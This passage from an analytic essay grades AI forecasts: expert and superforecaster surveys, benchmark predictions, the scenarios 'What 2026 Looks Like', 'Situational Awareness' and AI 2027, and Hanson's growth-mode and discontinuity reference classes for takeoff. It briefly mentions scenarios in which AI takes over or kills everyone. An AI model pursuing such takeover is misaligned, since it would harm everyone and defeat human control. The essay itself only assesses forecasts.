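Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation of labour requiring companies to adopt the technology as well as invent it, but AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore adoption and consider what is feasible. Its researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents think of computer work when asked about "every task" and of jobs such as surgeon or priest when asked about "every occupation".

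The form of the question also affects forecasts. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a year and asks for a probability, and gives the other half a probability and asks for a year. The two forms should logically produce the same forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts them by 10 to 15 years.

A survey's headline forecast also depends on how the answers are analysed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the same researchers' answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

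So no single date from these surveys deserves much trust. The shift between surveys is more informative because the wording of the questions hardly changed. After 2022, the forecast date moved 18 years earlier for the question about tasks and 66 years earlier for the question about occupations.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about takeoff. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Most of these researchers apparently expected human-level AI to have enormous effects, but not immediately.

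### Milestones that have come due

Some narrower forecasts from 2016 can already be checked. Respondents gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by about 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones in 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90. The solutions were already public when the model attempted the problems, which gave it an advantage. Even if AI needs another year or two to match the best entrants without that advantage, it will have reached the milestone more than two decades early.

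The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then. Their forecasts therefore erred in both directions, since they expected progress far too late in mathematics and too early in robot dexterity.

In 2023 the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do several more tasks by 2028, including downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI seems to be ahead of this forecast too. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems from METR, includes fine-tuning an older language model, and by the end of 2025 the best system's average score on RE-Bench was above that of human experts. However, RE-Bench provides working code to start from, which makes its tasks easier than they would be from scratch.

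### Steinhardt's contest

Most survey forecasts about 2050 can't be checked yet, so in 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict AI results on particular tests over the next four years. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual best score was about 50%, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a third test, which measures how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate tampering.

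The MATH result is often cited as proof that forecasters can't keep up with AI. It also shows how much can depend on the timing of one release. Google published the result at the very end of June 2022, and the best published score before then was about 7%. If Google had waited another week, a reader who saw only the June score would have concluded that the forecasters were too optimistic about MATH, even though they would still have been badly wrong about what was coming.

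### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The superforecasters' poor estimates of training costs also came from this tournament. The institute asked 172 questions of 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and encouraged them to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

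The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
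| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Math Olympiad, almost exactly the probability Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

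The four results in the table probably favour the experts by closer to 3 to 1 than 65 to 1. Multiplying the likelihood ratios in the last column gives about 65, but this treats the results as independent. Much better language models did well on all four tests, and anyone who had foreseen those models would have raised all four forecasts together. If that one development explains everything in the table, the ratio is about 3.

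The experts' advantage disappears outside AI. On questions in the experts' own fields, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

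Most individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so readers can't use the results to decide whose view of the next century to adopt.

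### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent survey produced much more accurate forecasts. Around the end of 2024, a group called the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
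| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. This raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some forecasters had an easier task than it appears from the table. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven problems.

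Epoch AI treats Cybench as the one clear miss. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. But the OSWorld forecast was nearly as far off. Epoch AI called it fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, then revised that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

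Forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

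Epoch AI also says the forecasters underestimated the risk that AI would help people make biological or chemical weapons, because they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of that risk to "high", and it did. But one event happening after they gave it a 30% chance is weak evidence that their forecast was too low.

### The newest dates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. If most of the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert expects that to happen by 2050. Together, these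 answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

| Who answered, and when | What must happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 2098 |
| AI Digest's forecasters, around the end of 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
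| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so by 2100 | 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | As for the experts | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |

AI Impacts and the AI Digest asked almost the same question at about the same time. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2042, and respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 2030. AI Impacts wrote to published researchers, whereas the AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and X, where readers are more likely to expect AI soon. The choice of respondents therefore moved the date by 12 years. Metaculus users also choose to take part, and their date for "weakly general" AI depends on the odd combination of tests that made Gato seem so important in 2022.

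Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, although they were the more sceptical group in 2022. They also expect faster progress on METR's time horizons. The median superforecaster thinks AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert says 2030 and the public 2037.

The experts' answers on this topic are hard to reconcile. In April 2026 the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, and they expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median forecast for eight hours was 2030. The two answers are consistent only if the experts expect progress to slow sharply soon after the end of 2026. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so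 many experts probably answered without seeing that result.

The institute first reported the panel's forecast as a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if she expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

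### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

The tournaments of 2021 and 2022 provide only narrow evidence for adding a few years of progress to every forecast. People who write questions about AI usually pick tests that existing systems do badly on and that companies are trying to beat. Rapid improvement is most likely on such tests. MATH and MMLU also appear in both tournaments, so the second partly repeats the first.

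Forecasts about AI products and deals tend to expect events too soon. Each edition of the State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report has graded 69 of them, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attributes the misses mostly to timing, and the examples it gives came true late. The 2023 edition, for instance, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer. Counting a partial hit as half, the predictions scored 63% on research and 38% on investment. The report grades its own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but it publishes a reason for every verdict. Progress on driverless cars and in radiology was also slower than optimists expected.

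The rule "forecasters underestimate AI" fits scores on written tests between 2021 and 2025 reasonably well, but it fits much of the other evidence badly. It may be out of date even for test scores, since the median forecasts for 2025 were close or moderately low on most benchmarks. It isn't clear whether the forecasts improved because the forecasters were predicting only one year ahead instead of three, were unusually optimistic about AI, or had seen earlier forecasters' mistakes. Optimism alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance.

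### From test scores to growth

Test scores alone would not show that a takeoff was happening. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy, with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A system could therefore beat human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do their jobs.

The revenue figures suggest that people find AI more useful than even enthusiasts expected. But $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of American output, so revenue could beat every forecast for a couple more years without much visible effect on economic growth.

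Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve, and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public what AI would do for the economy. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that respondents expected moderate AI progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the next five years. Even with rapid progress towards something like AGI, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

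Christiano's slow takeoff requires economic growth of about 19% a year. If the economists and superforecasters are right, AI could come close to AGI by 2030 without the boom he expects first. That would fit Yudkowsky's view that growth stays ordinary until very late, but it would fit equally well with companies taking decades to make use of AI. The forecasters may also be wrong, as they were about revenue. But growth changes slowly, and for such quantities the 2022 tournament gives more reason to trust the existing trend than any prediction of a break in it.

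## Detailed scenarios of the years to 2027

A scenario is a continuous story in which models, companies and governments affect one another, so it can go wrong in many more places than an answer to a survey or tournament question, which usually covers one thing. Three scenarios of the 2020s contain enough dated detail to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

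Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is only 2.5%. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that he and his co-authors tried to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. It therefore makes more sense to judge a detailed scenario by how many of its claims came true and how late the others are.

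### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

Kokotajlo worked forward one year at a time, asking what people would obviously do next with the technology they had. He finished the forecast more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

| Claim | Year in the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn back their training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
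| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2024 | Close. Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| New factories begin to end the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| Companies care less about bigger models and more about letting them work longer before answering | 2025 | Broadly right |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate ideological systems | By 2026 | Mostly wrong |

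In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user split the scenario's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged right fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every wrong prediction was rated at least 3, so the easy ones raised the overall score, as they did for Kurzweil.

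The result is still impressive. The technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones, and the grader thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Kokotajlo's story was right about when useful AI agents would arrive (by 2025) and about the broad sequence from chatbots to agents, but wrong about how companies would train them. A forecast that gave only the date would not have revealed this error. He expected companies to train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that this was "totally wrong". Companies trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead. He had also expected AI assistants to play video games with people, and hadn't worked out that processing the images would cost far more than it was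 worth.

Kokotajlo thinks writing scenarios is useful even before anyone can check them against events, because spelling out a plan that sounds reasonable in the abstract may reveal gaps in it. Writing them also led him to ask questions he would otherwise have missed, such as what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings.

### Why a vivid story seems more accurate than it was

Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. The LessWrong grader had found just over half of the predictions fully right.

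Such impressions are generous partly because a detailed story gives readers many chances to find a match. Kokotajlo had imagined a coalition of Mormons building its own internet. Nobody did, but Elon Musk bought Twitter and Donald Trump founded Truth Social, and Kokotajlo joked that things were perhaps on track. He has since counted the prediction as a failure. One of Collier's readers was more forgiving and argued that he had been right about propaganda, because chatbots flatter people and recommendation systems influence what they see. Although both do happen, the story described something different.

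Many of the correct predictions are also related, as Kurzweil's were, since higher costs, more revenue and more hype could all result from companies training larger models. People reread this scenario because it did well, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that did badly and were forgotten.

### Aschenbrenner's curves

Aschenbrenner built his story on trends that he expected to continue until 2027. Nathan Delisle checked them against public data in June 2025.

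| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Training compute for leading models grows about 3.2-fold a year | Uneven by mid-2025 |
| The largest training cluster grows from 100,000 leading chips in 2024 to a million in 2026 | About 100,000 to 150,000 in mid-2025, when the curve required 300,000 |
| A leading company's AI revenue reaches $10 billion a year by early 2025 and $20–40 billion by December | Microsoft reported $13 billion in January, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion by the end of the year |
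| Open-source models fade | Wrong |
| Models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Still open |

To check the compute curve, Delisle started from GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out in March 2023. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year gives

compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(*t*/2)

where *t* is the number of years since then. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the curve gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Delisle's speculative estimate of the true figure was 1.5 × 10²⁶, or 57% of that. Grok 3 was more than twice as high as the curve, while Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was at less than a fifth of it. Delisle suggested that a fuller count of the operations might bring Behemoth back up to the curve, but GPT-4's starting figure would then need the same correction.

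Delisle concluded that Aschenbrenner's overall pace was roughly right, but two of his other checks support this less well than he thought. He estimated that better algorithms had brought a gain of 3.5 to 10 times since GPT-4, and treated it as 15 months of progress. By June 2025, 27 months had passed, so the gain was 1.7 to 2.8 times a year, below the 3.2 that Aschenbrenner predicted. Epoch AI's measured rate of about 3 is closer to the prediction. Delisle also found AI's share of American electricity almost exactly on schedule at nearly 3%, but he had included power that companies had only contracted for. Without it, the share was about 1%.

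Later graders relied heavily on AI. Jamie Harris had Claude do most of the checking for *How did Leo do* (2026), which covers events up to March. Harris's readers disputed whether the race between the United States and China, a central part of Aschenbrenner's essay, had developed as he expected. A scorecard from mid-2026, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), marked three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Its author warns that more than 30% of the scorecard's text is probably AI-generated.

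AI graders may be fine for looking up a revenue figure, but they need checking. The LessWrong grader of Kokotajlo's scenario had also tried OpenAI's o3-mini without web access, and the model's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Newer models with web access would probably do better, though neither of these gradings includes a similar test of them.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

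*AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff at a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. AI takes over all of the company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone.

| Claim | Date in the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
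| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months, by the authors' estimate |
| China combines its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| The leading company can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Mid-2026 | Not yet, according to the authors |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matches the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. Progress on SWE-bench was among the slowest. The best score started at 72% and had to rise 13 points by mid-2025 to match the scenario, but it rose 2.5 points.

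They then averaged the predictions within each category and combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, or "roughly 65%". A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They reasonably preferred the lower figure, though it is less favorable to them, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

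METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of AI 2027's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on its originally published graph, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of research was far behind schedule. One of the forecasters explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was in early 2025.

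The authors thought most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some were easy, and the authors acknowledged that their account of how companies train a model's personality was already true when they published it. Others were vague, and a reader pointed out that they had predicted models would be "frequently updated" without saying how often.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. But they had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks such as SWE-bench, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter list. Their worst miss was on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. They said AI seemed much more prominent anyway and wondered whether they should have picked a different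 measure. They may be right, but Kurzweil defended several of his predictions in much the same way.

### What 75% of the pace means

If progress runs at 75% of a scenario's pace, everything takes 1/0.75 times as long. An event that *AI 2027* placed 24 months after publication, in April 2027, would happen after 24/0.75 = 32 months, in December 2027. At 65%, it would happen after about 37 months, in May 2028.

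Kokotajlo uses the same method for full coding automation. The scenario places it at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the method also stretches its one-year takeoff to about a year and a half. But the pace before the takeoff is very weak evidence of how long the takeoff will last, since someone who expects it to last ten years could agree with nearly everything the scenario predicted for 2025. Slower growth in computing power could also delay later events more than early ones. When the authors allowed for this in early 2026, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

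### The authors' changing dates

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that AI's predicted destruction of the world had been delayed. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, says the forecasters had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. According to Longterm Wiki, the forecasters objected that the press had compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one.

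The mode is the most likely year, and it can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029. The year 2027 was also a mode for *AI 2027*, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. During 2025, the authors moved their dates later, but by less than the headlines implied.

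| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | After 2027 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It will be hard to tell when either milestone has been reached, because no company is likely to face such a choice.

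*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made that change mainly because of a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. They think this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although most other measures had been behind it in August. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the authors say they published quickly and may have made errors.

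In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but the forecasters are urging companies and governments to slow it down. If they succeed, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 would not make the forecasts wrong. Under the same assumption, Zvi has said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

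## What the cases share and which past technologies to compare AI with

Forecasters in the eight cases erred in both directions, and the direction depended largely on what they had misjudged.

| Case | Forecast | Result by late 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Everyday technology in 2009 and 2019 | Mostly late or wrong | Adoption |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | A sudden jump by one small project, or a speed-up of the whole economy | Not due | Mechanism: Yudkowsky thought AI would need little hardware, and Hanson trusted hand-entered knowledge |
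| Driverless cars | Large fleets by about 2021 | Late | Reliability |
| Radiology | AI better than radiologists by 2021, so no need to train more | Late, except for some kinds of scan | Adoption, and reliability in new hospitals |
| Go and the Olympiad | A win over a top Go professional in about 2024, and Olympiad gold by 2025 unlikely | Early | Inputs, if extra investment explains the jump in Go |
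| Computing power | Transformative AI in about 2050 (Cotra) | Not due, but effective compute grew faster than forecast | Inputs, mainly better algorithms |
| Surveys and tournaments | Test scores for 2022 to 2025, and human-level AI decades away | Most scores early, human-level AI not due | Mechanism: few foresaw language models improving at so many tasks together |
| Scenarios | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Early milestones somewhat late, the rest not due | Mechanism: how agents learn and how much they speed up research |

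Forecasters who misjudged reliability or adoption gave dates that were too early, while those who misjudged the inputs to AI progress, such as investment and better algorithms, mostly gave dates that were too late.

AI also reached many test scores sooner than expected, while driving and reading scans took longer. How much harm a mistake can do seems to matter more than whether the work is a test, because AI companies' revenue beat the forecasts too, and that money came from paying customers. Mistakes do little harm on a test or in much of the software those customers buy, but they can do serious harm in a taxi or a hospital.

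An older set of forecasts shows a similar split outside AI. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95%. The four best-rated forecasts concerned cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts and lasers. The four worst-rated concerned human hibernation (two forecasts), digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

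The eight AI cases aren't a random sample, so forecasters can't use them to estimate an error rate for the next forecast. They would need a larger set of similar events to do that.

### How reference classes work

In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster picks a set of similar cases, finds out how often the outcome happened in it, and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from the book *Superforecasting* about whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. About 62% of American households do, so a good forecaster starts at 62% before considering anything about the Renzettis.

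Starting with the details can make a forecast worse. In an experiment described in *Inside outside view*, students who pictured how and where they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

Forecasts about households or students' Christmas shopping can draw on past cases of the same kind. But nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so a forecaster must choose among sets of events that each resemble it in only some ways.

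| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests about takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Past promises about AI | Products mostly came years late | A later start than enthusiasts expect, but nothing about speed |
| Technologies in general | Most had little visible effect on world growth | A slow takeoff, or none |
| Economic growth modes | Growth sped up more than a hundredfold with farming and again with industry | A worldwide speed-up within a few years |
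| Human evolution | One species developed science after fairly small changes to its brain | A sudden, local takeoff |

Judging a new promise by the record of past promises can give it a very low probability. Of the driverless-car forecasts that Brooks collected, 18 had come due and none had come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one success and one failure to that record, which gives the next such promise a 1 in 20 chance of coming true. The record of test-score forecasts would give a very different answer, because the pessimists did worse on those.

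In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology affected it much. A complex product has thousands of parts, so a huge improvement to one part improves the whole only slightly. But he thinks machines that could replace people would be different, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Whether AI is such a technology therefore depends on how much human work it can take over.

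### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson prefers to compare human-level AI with much rarer events. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled two million years of world output as a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
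| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

The 6.3-year doubling time is the pace that industry eventually reaches in the model; when he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. If the next mode brings a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version of the paper says that the data only "weakly" suggest a doubling time of "days, not years".

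In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later restatement of the argument, Hanson notes that each transition took less time than one doubling under the old growth mode. By that pattern, the next would take less than 15 years. In his magazine article, he estimates that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Growth over those five years would count as a slow takeoff.

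These figures depend heavily on the model. In the article, growth speeds up 60- to 250-fold, from a doubling every 15 years to one every week to a month. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by that much gives a doubling every three weeks to three months. The article's shorter times fit the 6.3-year doubling time better. In the paper, Hanson also tried adding four growth modes together. That model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

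The data are poor too. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published his own model of long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might reveal no more than an informal argument. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may also have accelerated continuously, without separate modes. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* includes a more modest argument that holds despite these doubts. Growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so we should assign some probability to another speed-up.

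Yudkowsky prefers to compare AI with human evolution, but that is a single case. Human evolution is also the start of Hanson's hunting mode, where it looks gradual because the population took about two million years to grow from 10,000 to 4 million. It looks sudden only when one compares what humans and chimpanzees can do now. Nobody has a rule for converting either pace into months of AI progress.

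### The search for sudden jumps

None of these comparisons shows how often a technology improves abruptly. To find out, the researchers behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last updated in 2020, looked for inventions that might have caused a jump. They chose something to measure in each case, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, and collected its history. They then calculated how far each new record was ahead of the earlier trend:

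years ahead = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years ahead. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

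They examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. (The announcement opens with 37 trends, but its summary and statistics use 38.) Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
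- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can cause a jump. Until then, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and their speed had been rising slowly for about eighty years. Plane speeds had been rising much more quickly since 1903, but no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do it averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which put it 351 years ahead of the trend. The jump came when planes' range became long enough for the crossing, so someone who had followed both range and speed could have seen it coming. AI might make a similar jump at a job where it improves steadily but is useless until it reaches some level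 of reliability.

Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had doubled in power twice, from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. That increase required about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' own calculation gives about 7,000 years.

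The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If explosives had been improving by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the atomic bomb would have been about three million years ahead of the trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead, but only 11 or 13 if we assume the growth in ship size was already accelerating.

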